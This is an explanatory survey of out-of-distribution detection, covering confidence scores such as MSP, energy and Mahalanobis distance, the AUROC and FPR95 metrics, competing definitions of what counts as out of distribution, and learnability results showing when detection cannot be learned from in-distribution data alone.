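# Open problems in out-of-distribution detection: theory, unknown unknowns and reliability in deployment

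## How out-of-distribution detection works and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a deployed machine-learning model receives inputs unlike its training data, so that the system can abstain, raise an alarm or hand the case to a person. Most research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, but the same problem arises with text, speech, medical scans and self-driving car sensors.

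A classifier has a fixed list of labels and returns one of them for any input. If it is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then shown an aeroplane, it will still answer "cat" or "dog". Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption, meaning that the model works as if no classes existed beyond those in its training data.

One might hope that the aeroplane would at least get an unsure answer, something near 50% for each label. Often it doesn't. The last layer of the network computes one number per label, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With zₖ for the logit of label k, the probability of that label is

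p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown an aeroplane and gives a logit of 5 for cat and 1 for dog. Softmax turns these into a probability of about 98% for cat. Because the two probabilities must add up to one, the 98% measures only how far cat is ahead of dog, not how much the picture resembles a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) uses the same example and explains why training doesn't prevent the error. A network can separate cats from dogs without learning what distinguishes either from aeroplanes, so an aeroplane that shares a feature separating the two gets a confident label. The exponential in softmax makes this worse by turning small differences between logits into large differences in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural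 Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

### Score, threshold, decision

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, here photographs of cats and dogs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other distribution. A detector tries to tell them apart by computing a score, a single number usually derived from quantities inside the classifier, and comparing it with a fixed threshold. If the score falls on the ID side, the detector accepts the input and the system outputs the classifier's label as usual. Otherwise, the detector flags the input and the system responds as its designers specified.

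Conventions differ between papers on whether a high score marks an input as normal or as out-of-distribution, and negating the score switches between the two. For the three scores below, a high value means the input looks normal, and the detector flags any input that scores below the threshold.

Developers normally have to choose the threshold without a sample of the OOD inputs the detector will later receive. They usually set it on ID data so that a large share of ID inputs pass, as *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) does. For example, a developer could compute scores for 1,000 cat and dog photographs held out of training and set the threshold just above the 50 lowest. The detector will then flag about 5% of later cat and dog photographs, as long as they come from the same distribution.

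Those 5% are false alarms, which are ID inputs that the detector flags. The opposite error is a miss, an OOD input that the detector accepts. Power is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, so power and the miss rate add up to 100%. Moving the threshold up reduces misses but increases false alarms. ID data are enough to fix the false-alarm rate in advance, but the miss rate depends on which OOD inputs arrive, and the ID data contain no information about that.

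### Three standard scores

The oldest of the three is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. It is simply the probability of the winning label:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this number can mislead when taken by itself, as with the aeroplane and the 91% for noise, but is still useful for detection. Detection requires only a difference in values, and OOD inputs tend to get somewhat lower values than ID inputs that the model classifies correctly.

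Liu and colleagues' energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax throws away. With a temperature parameter set to 1, the energy of an input is E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), and the score is the negative energy:

−E(x) = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The aeroplane with logits 5 and 1 therefore has the same MSP, 98%, as a cat photograph with logits 10 and 6, but their negative energies are about 5.02 and 10.02. In general, log MSP(x) equals the largest logit minus the negative energy, so the MSP discards the size of the largest logit, while the energy score keeps it. Liu and colleagues argue that this size helps to identify ID inputs, because it tends to be greater for them. They illustrate this with two real images put through a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. One image came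 from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 image had an MSP of 1.0 and the SVHN image 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

The third score leaves the logits aside and looks one layer earlier, at the list of numbers (the feature vector) from which the network computes them. Write h(x) for the features of an input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the training features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. They estimate the centre μₖ of each cloud by averaging, and they estimate one covariance matrix S, which describes the spread and tilt of the clouds and which all classes share. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

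M(x) = maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The matrix S⁻¹ rescales distance by the spread of the data. Suppose the clouds have a variance of 9 along one feature and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. A point 3 units from the nearest centre scores an unremarkable −1 if it lies along the first feature, but −9 if it lies along the second.

None of the three requires retraining the network, which is a large part of their appeal. Other methods change the training. Outlier exposure, for example, trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on chosen examples of OOD data. Researchers also disagree about whether any of these scores detects novelty itself or only something that often accompanies it.

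### Kinds of shift

A semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs, so no available label is right. A covariate shift changes the input's appearance but not its correct label, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes both shifts using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Semantic shift changes both P(Y) and P(X), while covariate shift changes only P(X). *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes covariate shift more exactly, as a shift that leaves the distribution of labels given the input unchanged.

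*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes, with examples from driving. For a car's vision system trained without bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift. Night driving is a covariate shift for the same system, because the categories may be familiar but performance can be expected to drop. An unfamiliar kind of object on a dark road combines the two. Most detection research aims to detect semantic shift, so a detector should accept a blurred image of a dog and the classifier should label it "dog", though not everyone agrees that covariate shift should pass without an alarm.

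Researchers also sort OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, as a fox resembles a dog, while far-OOD inputs, such as an aeroplane, do not. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD datasets as those that also have an obviously different style. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), pairs CIFAR-10 with two near-OOD collections of everyday objects, after deleting 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR-10's ten classes. The far-OOD group consists of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

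Ranking other datasets by closeness in meaning works for ten classes, but ImageNet-1K, the large photograph collection that serves as the harder test, has a thousand. Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to do this for ImageNet, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on each. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined.

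### AUROC and FPR95

A detector's false-alarm and miss rates depend on its threshold, so comparing two detectors at arbitrary thresholds is weak evidence of which is better. The most common summary, AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random ID input as more normal than a random OOD input, with ties counting half.

Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. This gives six pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD inputs, so those four pairs are in the right order. The ID input at 0.6 scores higher than the OOD input at 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7, which gives one more correct pair. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%, compared with 50% for a detector that guesses.

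The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the area gives the same answer. The curve plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves:

| Threshold | False alarms (ID flagged) | Power (OOD flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Power is 1/2 for false-alarm rates below 1/3 and 1 for higher rates, so the area under the curve is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6.

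*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. This is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate, so lower is better. In the example of 1,000 cats and dogs, that threshold sits just above the lowest 50 scores. If we add 200 OOD images and 80 of them score above the threshold, FPR95 is 40% and power is 60%.

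FPR stands for "false positive rate", which confuses people because a false positive usually means a false alarm. The name comes from papers that treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Others treat OOD as the positive class, including Zhang and colleagues and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error. Their FPR at 95% is the share of ID inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the running example, that means raising the threshold until it catches 190 of the 200 OOD images. If 300 of the 1,000 cats and dogs also fell below it, the FPR would be 30%, for the same detector on the same data. AUROC is the same under either convention.

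AUROC and FPR95 can give different impressions of the same detector. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against six OOD datasets, counting ID as positive. The MSP averaged an AUROC of 90.9% but an FPR95 of 51%, meaning that it missed about half of the OOD images when it wrongly flagged 5% of ID images. The energy score raised AUROC by one point, to 91.9%, but cut FPR95 to 33%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, while FPR95 measures performance at one plausible threshold. Neither metric accounts for the base rate, the share of inputs in deployment that are OOD.

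Zhang and colleagues' comparison of some 40 methods includes all three standard scores. These are their AUROC figures, in per cent:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |

A score's results depend on the network and the OOD data used to test it. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score is barely better than guessing, and the simple baseline from 2016 is competitive. But in a comparison in *MahaVar* (2026) on the same five OOD datasets, the Mahalanobis score averages 87.1% and energy 72.4%. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a refined version called Mahalanobis++ leads energy by 91.3% to 88.0% in one set of results and trails it by 72.0% to 82.9% in another.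 Zhang and colleagues likewise found no method that won across all their benchmarks.

### Where the field came from

The problem of OOD detection is older than deep learning. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, trace it to work on novelty detection, which Markou and Singh surveyed in 2003, and on open-set recognition, which Scheirer and colleagues took up in 2013. Novelty detection only requires picking out inputs that belong to no training class. Open-set recognition and OOD detection also require the system to label familiar inputs correctly. Yang and colleagues regard these two as essentially one problem, tested differently. Open-set researchers usually hold back some classes of a single dataset, while OOD researchers take the unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead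 treat open-set recognition as the part of OOD detection in which the new classes come from the same domain as the old.

The subject entered the AI safety literature in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and colleagues listed research problems about accidents with machine-learning systems. Some of these researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. The group wanted models that often perform well on a new distribution and can detect when they are performing badly, so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person. They worried about silent failures, such as a wrong diagnosis made with so much confidence that nobody checks it.

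Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper followed a few months later. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with the test procedure still in use, which treats one existing dataset as ID and others as OOD. The MSP separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, but for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it separated newspaper text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 61%. The paper also used the MSP to predict which ID inputs the model would get wrong, and researchers have argued since about how that task relates to OOD detection.

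Three questions remain open after ten years of further methods. When is detection possible if the training data contain no examples of what the detector should flag? How far can designers prepare a system for inputs that nobody anticipated? Does a good AUROC or FPR95 on a benchmark predict reliability in deployments where a missed detection is dangerous?

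## What counts as out of distribution

Whether a detector can find OOD inputs depends on which inputs count as OOD. The usual definition is based on the distribution an input comes from. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) formalizes this with two distinct distributions over images, P and Q, and a hidden variable that determines which of them each test image is drawn from. The detector receives only the image and must infer which distribution it came from.

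Under this definition, whether an image is OOD depends on where it came from, which may not be clear from the image itself. Suppose P consists of pet owners' photographs of cats and dogs, and Q consists of pictures from a wildlife camera. If a house cat walks past the camera, the picture is OOD, even though a pet owner could have taken almost the same one.

Judging whether an input came from P or Q requires knowing both distributions and the base rate, meaning how often inputs come from Q. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions centred on 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input of 2 can come from either, though its density is about 4.5 times higher under Q. If 10% of all inputs come from Q, the probability that this one did is about 33%. If half of them do, it is about 82%. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022), following Bishop, describes OOD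 detection as this kind of choice between two distributions, but developers rarely know the second one.

A training set is only a finite sample, so it doesn't fully reveal the distribution it came from. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a training set of cats and dogs can have "holes" where breeds are missing. A hole may mean that the distribution excludes the breed or only that the breed is rare, and the training set looks the same in both cases. If a breed makes up 1 in 10,000 dog photographs, a random sample of 5,000 will contain none of them about 61% of the time.

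*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* instead defines OOD inputs as all possible inputs outside an ID region of input space. This makes OOD a property of the input itself, but requires someone to specify the region's boundary.

### A photograph made brighter

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show how hard that is. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured how often a standard image classifier still labeled them correctly.

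| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

At factor 2, the classifier has lost 13 percentage points of accuracy but still labels four images in five correctly. The largest drop, 25 points, comes between factors 2 and 3. Brightness varies continuously, so a different choice of steps would put the largest drop somewhere else, and it doesn't mark a natural boundary. Even at factor 4, accuracy is well above the 10% that guessing would give.

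Single images don't show where the boundary is either. The classifier labels one of Guérin and colleagues' example cats correctly at all four levels, but gets one of the frogs wrong before any brightening. They ask whether the most heavily brightened dog image still shows a dog. For their own experiments, they used images brightened by a factor of 3 as OOD, which is as defensible as the alternatives. Benchmarks that take their OOD images from other datasets don't require a decision about how much brightening makes an image OOD.

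### Inside and outside the training data

One might try to separate ID from OOD inputs by geometry rather than brightness, counting inputs inside the convex hull of a set of images as ID and those outside it as OOD. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the images, computed pixel by pixel with non-negative weights that add up to one. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

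Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that defining in-distribution inputs as those inside the convex hull of the training data fails, because almost no new inputs lie inside it. They start from a theorem about N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of those N points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

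The result is similar for real images. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of the training images. Using the features inside a network instead of pixels makes little difference unless very few features are used. Balestriero and colleagues tested random subsets of a network's 512 features and found that 92% of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull with 10 features, 21% with 20, and none with 30.

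Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the number of features overstates the number of dimensions the network uses. He compressed a layer of 128 features with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. The classifier worked about as well as before with only eight numbers, and sometimes with four, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that methods for reducing dimensions can make points look enclosed when they are not. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers this by showing that the compression keeps what the classifier needs, but it doesn't show that the compression preserves the geometry.

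The hull is a poor candidate for the ID region, so the dispute matters less for OOD detection than it may seem. An even blend of a cat photograph and a dog photograph lies inside the hull, though it looks like a double exposure. The test images outside the hull are not far from it, and the farthest that Yousefzadeh found was about a quarter of the hull's diameter away. Bonnasse-Gahot himself concludes that closeness to training examples predicts accuracy better than hull membership does. But closeness is a matter of degree, so using it to define the ID region requires a cut-off.

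### Four definitions and some hard cases

Researchers use several working definitions of "out of distribution". The table shows how four of them apply to a photograph brightened by a factor of 3, a cartoon of a dog, a photograph of a breed missing from the training set, and a medical scan corrupted by a machine fault.

| Definition of OOD | Bright photo | Cartoon dog | Unseen breed | Corrupted scan |
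|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | ID | ID, if "dog" covers drawings | ID if the label is "dog", OOD if the labels are breeds | ID while a doctor can still read it |
| Changed appearance | OOD | OOD | OOD if the distribution excludes the breed, ID if it is missing by chance | OOD |
| Low density | Depends on the cut-off | OOD, if training used only photographs | Depends on how rare the breed is | Depends on how rare such faults are |
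| Accuracy of a set below a limit | OOD at a limit of 75%, ID at 50% | Depends on the model and the limit | Depends on the model and the limit | Depends on the model and the limit |

Under the **new-label** definition, only semantic shift counts as OOD. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) points out that this definition does not depend on the classifier, so two developers with the same label list should agree on every case, even if they use different networks. *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) also argues that the OOD inputs of practical interest are those that differ in meaning within a specified context.

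The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data can only be as precise as the definitions of the labels. The compilers of RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of scanned documents, never published definitions of its categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that later studies used receipts and business cards as OOD documents, although the "budget" category contains receipts and the "resume" category contains business cards. Without published definitions, those researchers had no way to know this. Corrupted scans raise a related difficulty. A mildly damaged scan still has a correct label, but at some level of damage it no longer has one, and nobody can say exactly what that level is.

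A broader definition also counts covariate shift, such as a change in the appearance of images, as OOD. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration* gives the example of a switch from natural images to cartoons. This definition doesn't depend on the classifier, but taken strictly it makes almost everything OOD, because a new camera or a different season also changes the distribution.

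Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such inputs. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count all of them as ID and others as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that counting them as OOD contradicts the aim of building models that work beyond their training distribution. Li and colleagues add that designers build networks to ignore some changes in appearance, such as an object's position in the frame. A detector that flags these changes would reject inputs that the network can handle.

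Yang and colleagues accept this for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones such as classifying medical images, where they expect a model to reject anything that deviates from its training distribution. They also offer a broader definition, in which an input is OOD if the model cannot, or should not, generalise to it. I think this definition is better because "should not" makes it explicit that the answer depends on how serious an error would be. Brightening an image can therefore leave it ID for a photo album but make it OOD if it is a hospital scan.

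One definition counts an input x as OOD if it has **low density** p(x) under the training distribution. TransferLab's *perfect density models* describes a version that appears in a 1994 paper by Bishop. This version sets a cut-off λ so that 99% of the distribution's probability lies where p(x) > λ, and counts everything else as OOD. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, every value more than about 2.6 from the mean is OOD.

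This definition gives an exact boundary that doesn't depend on the classifier. However, the 99% is a convention, and it makes 1% of ID inputs OOD. A photograph of a rare breed can fall below the cut-off even though its label is obvious. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so in practice the boundary depends on the model used to estimate it.

In high dimensions, the definition also differs from what people mean by "unusual". A normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, so the centre counts as ID, yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 55 standard deviations away. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* uses this example to warn against confusing a lack of samples with a low density.

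**Accuracy of a set.** Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of inputs OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a limit that the user fixes in advance. The brightened images become OOD at factor 2 with a limit of 90%, at factor 3 with 75%, and at factor 4 with 50%. The limit is still a choice, but a hospital or a carmaker can justify it by the errors it is willing to tolerate.

Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that the definition depends on the model, so the same brightened images could be OOD for one network and ID for a more robust one. They also acknowledge that it classifies whole sets rather than individual images. If half of a set consists of original images and half of images at factor 4, its accuracy is about 66%. With a limit of 60%, the mixed set is ID, although the brightened half would be OOD by itself. Applying the definition to a single image doesn't solve this,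 because accuracy is then either 0 or 1 and the definition only tests whether the prediction is wrong.

I don't think any of the four definitions is right for every purpose. The danger in practice is that readers can mistake a result obtained under one definition for a result about another. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal make this complaint about generalisation research, where people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their progress holds only in limited cases. They ask researchers to state which shifts their work covers.

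### Models trained on the web

With foundation models, developers often can no longer inspect the training set. Companies train these models on very broad data, much of it from the web, before they or others adapt them to particular tasks. Many companies don't disclose the data, and even when they do, it is hard to name something that a collection of that size certainly lacks.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a small language model on machine-written children's stories, which they expected to contain no typing errors. Misspelt words are OOD for that model by construction. They then tested existing models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after adding typing errors to the questions. With errors in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-4o mini's fell from 82.1%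 to 74.9%. With errors in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 68.8%.

This looks a lot like the brightness example, except that models trained on web text have presumably read plenty of misspelt words. It therefore isn't clear that these questions are OOD for them in the original sense, though they may be OOD under the definition by accuracy, depending on the limit.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining OOD separately for each stage of training. A language model is typically pretrained on a broad collection of text, then fine-tuned on examples of instructions and good responses, then trained further on people's preferences between answers. Each stage k has its own data distribution, and an input is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that distribution, for instance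 because its density is below a threshold τₖ. The input is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for at least one stage that matters to the task.

A coding instruction in an unusual format may be in distribution (ID) for pretraining, which covered plenty of code, but out of distribution (OOD) for fine-tuning, which never covered that format. If the model fails, it has failed to follow the instruction, but it probably has the relevant knowledge. With a question about yesterday's news, the model lacks the knowledge because the information was never in the pretraining data. Looking up information would help with the news question but would do little for the coding instruction.

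That helps with diagnosis, but the boundary problem remains, because each stage now has its own threshold and somebody has to decide which stages matter. Wang and colleagues also distinguish reference distributions that are fully observable, where a representative sample is available, from those that are only partially observable or not observable at all. Pretraining data are often not fully observable, and in those cases an outsider can't check the definition directly. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for usable signs that the model is handling an input badly, which moves the target of detection from the distribution towards the model's performance.

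Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) go further in criticizing the new-label definition. In *OODBench*, they argue that defining OOD by unseen categories is "theoretically ill-posed and empirically unverifiable" for vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. They call it ill-posed because these models have no fixed list of categories and learn from loosely matched images and text, in which concepts are open-ended and overlap. They call it unverifiable because the training data for most of the leading models are not public, so nobody can confirm that a category was absent.

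Their replacement applies to pairs of an image and a category. A pair is OOD if the object is in the picture but has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. For example, a football photograph with a cup at its edge could be ID for "player" and OOD for "cup", although both are everyday categories. To find such pairs, Lin and colleagues used models that score how well an image matches a description, looked for objects with unexpectedly poor scores, and had people check the results. This gave them about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, on which current vision-language models did markedly worse than on ordinary ones.

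These pairs may not be OOD. Small objects in the background are common in photographs, and selecting pairs with poor matching scores would pick out difficult questions whether or not they were underrepresented in training. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the training distribution. Lin and colleagues also report that the pairs overlap very little in meaning with the training data of open models. This is more direct evidence, but they can't run the same comparison for closed models.

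A simpler reply to both papers is that a developer who uses a foundation model for a narrow task doesn't need to know what the model saw in pretraining. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, define the ID classes by the task. They worked with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place each image close to its description. The user supplies a list of class names, and the detector compares a new image with the sentence "this is a photo of a …" for each name. It applies softmax to the similarities and flags the image if the largest value is too low. If the list includes "dog" but not "wolf", a photograph of a wolf is OOD, even if CLIP has seen thousands of wolves. Adding "wolf" to the list makes the photograph ID without any change to the model.

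*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same definition and states that OOD status now does not depend on CLIP's pretraining data or its ability to generalise. With ImageNet-1K's class names as the list, Ming and colleagues' detector reached an average AUROC of 91.5% without training on any ID images. Miyai and colleagues caution that the usual OOD datasets for ImageNet differ a lot from it in meaning, which may make them easy to separate.

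A list of class names can identify only inputs with new labels as OOD. Safety engineers use a broader notion, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system has to work safely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines OOD relative to that domain. For example, a hospital that uses a foundation model to sort chest X-rays could specify its scanners and patient groups, collect several thousand images under those conditions, and test the model on them. Those images could serve as the reference distribution. An image from a new scanner would then be outside the tested conditions, whatever the pretraining data contained.

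I find this reply convincing for tasks that somebody can describe in advance. But it depends on the description, which can be as vague as RVL-CDIP's categories, and a model can still give a wrong answer on a familiar image. The reply is much less useful for a chat assistant that anyone can ask about anything. Wang and colleagues call such a deployment open-ended, meaning that designers cannot list or bound the possible shifts beforehand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the inputs to an interactive model also depend partly on the model's own behaviour. A sample of conversations with one version of an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to what people will ask the next.

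## When detection can be learned from training data alone

The training set normally contains no examples of what the detector should flag, however a developer defines "out of distribution". *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, uses learning theory to study whether in-distribution (ID) samples alone can be enough to learn a detector. An extended journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds results about AUROC.

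### The learning problem

Fang and colleagues use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm succeeds if, given enough samples, it will with high probability come close to the best possible result. Here, the algorithm receives n labelled samples from the ID distribution and returns a rule h, which either gives an input one of the known labels or flags it as OOD. Inputs in deployment come from a mixture in which a share α, the base rate, is OOD. The algorithm gets no information about α or the OOD distribution.

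Write R_in(h) for the rule's average loss on ID inputs and R_out(h) for its average loss on OOD inputs. If there is only one ID class and every error costs 1, these are the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. The overall risk is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

A detector that wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs and misses 40% of OOD inputs has a risk of 0.085 if 10% of all inputs are OOD, and 0.225 if half are.

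For a single known pair of an ID and an OOD distribution, there would be little to learn, because the designer could build the right rule into the algorithm. Fang and colleagues therefore define learnability over a set of possible pairs. Detection is learnable over the set if there are an algorithm A and error bounds ε(n) that shrink to 0 as n grows, such that

E[R_α(A(S)) − inf_h R_α(h)] ≤ ε(n)

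for every pair in the set and every α. A(S) is the rule that the algorithm returns for the sample S, E averages over samples, and inf_h R_α(h) is the lowest risk that the available rules can reach or approach on that pair. This compares the algorithm only with the best available rule, so a problem can be learnable even though every detector for it is poor. It is also a worst-case definition, since the same ε(n) has to hold for the least favourable pair.

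In ordinary classification, many classes of rules are learnable even when the set of allowed distributions includes every possible one. Fang and colleagues show that this isn't true of OOD detection.

### Overlapping distributions

Suppose ID inputs are uniform from 0 to 2 and OOD inputs are uniform from 1 to 3. Both distributions have a density of 0.5 between 1 and 2, so accepting any part of that range adds as much to the miss rate as flagging it would add to the false-alarm rate. The two rates therefore add up to at least 0.5 for any rule. The table shows three rules that reach this minimum.

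| Rule accepts | False alarms | Misses | Risk at α = 0.1 | Risk at α = 0.5 | Risk at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best possible risk is the smaller of α/2 and (1 − α)/2, so it tends to 0 as α approaches 0 or 1. To be near-optimal at both ends, a single rule would need almost no false alarms and almost no misses, which is impossible here. Any fixed rule has a risk at least 0.25 above the best possible at one end or the other. More ID data can't help, because the argument holds even for an algorithm that has both distributions built in.

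Fang and colleagues express this as the linear condition:

inf_h R_α(h) = (1 − α) inf_h R_in(h) + α inf_h R_out(h)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0, because accepting everything causes no false alarms and flagging everything causes no misses. The left-hand side is 0.25 at α = 0.5, so the condition fails. Fang and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary whenever α is unknown and can take any value. For a single pair, it is also sufficient.

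Any overlap between the ID and OOD distributions violates the condition if the available rules can bring each of the two risks to 0, even if different rules are needed for each. Detection therefore isn't learnable over the set of all pairs, except with trivial classes of rules. If the ID classes overlap with one another, however, no rule has an ID risk of 0, and Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection may be learnable in some of these cases.

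The argument also assumes that α is unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give the algorithm α, and overlap then no longer rules out learning. With α = 0.1, an algorithm that always accepts inputs from 0 to 2 is optimal for the pair above. It still misses half of the OOD inputs, so learnability here does not mean good detection.

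They also give an example in which overlap makes it a mistake to tune the detector separately from the classifier. Two ID classes and the OOD inputs all have the same uniform distribution, the two classes are equally common, and 40% of inputs are OOD. A detector tuned on its own accepts everything, since 60% of inputs are ID. The classifier then has to guess between the two labels, and the system is wrong 70% of the time, whereas flagging everything as OOD would be wrong only 60% of the time.

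AUROC does not depend on α, so it avoids the part of the problem that comes from the unknown base rate, but not the rest. Suppose ID inputs are 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the OOD input is always 1 in one pair of distributions and always 2 in another. Ranking 1 as the most abnormal value gives the best possible AUROC on the first pair, 5/6, but at most 1/2 on the second. Ranking 1 and 2 as equally abnormal gives 2/3 on both. No ranking reaches 5/6 on both pairs, and the ID data are identical in both, so a detector cannot learn from them which ranking to use. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

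### Why disjoint supports are not enough

The support of a distribution is the region in which it can produce points. If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, a rule that accepts exactly the ID support makes no errors. Yet Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all pairs of distributions with disjoint supports if the rules have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged points in every possible way. The theorem also assumes that each point is flagged by at least one rule and that there is no cap on how many points a rule can accept.

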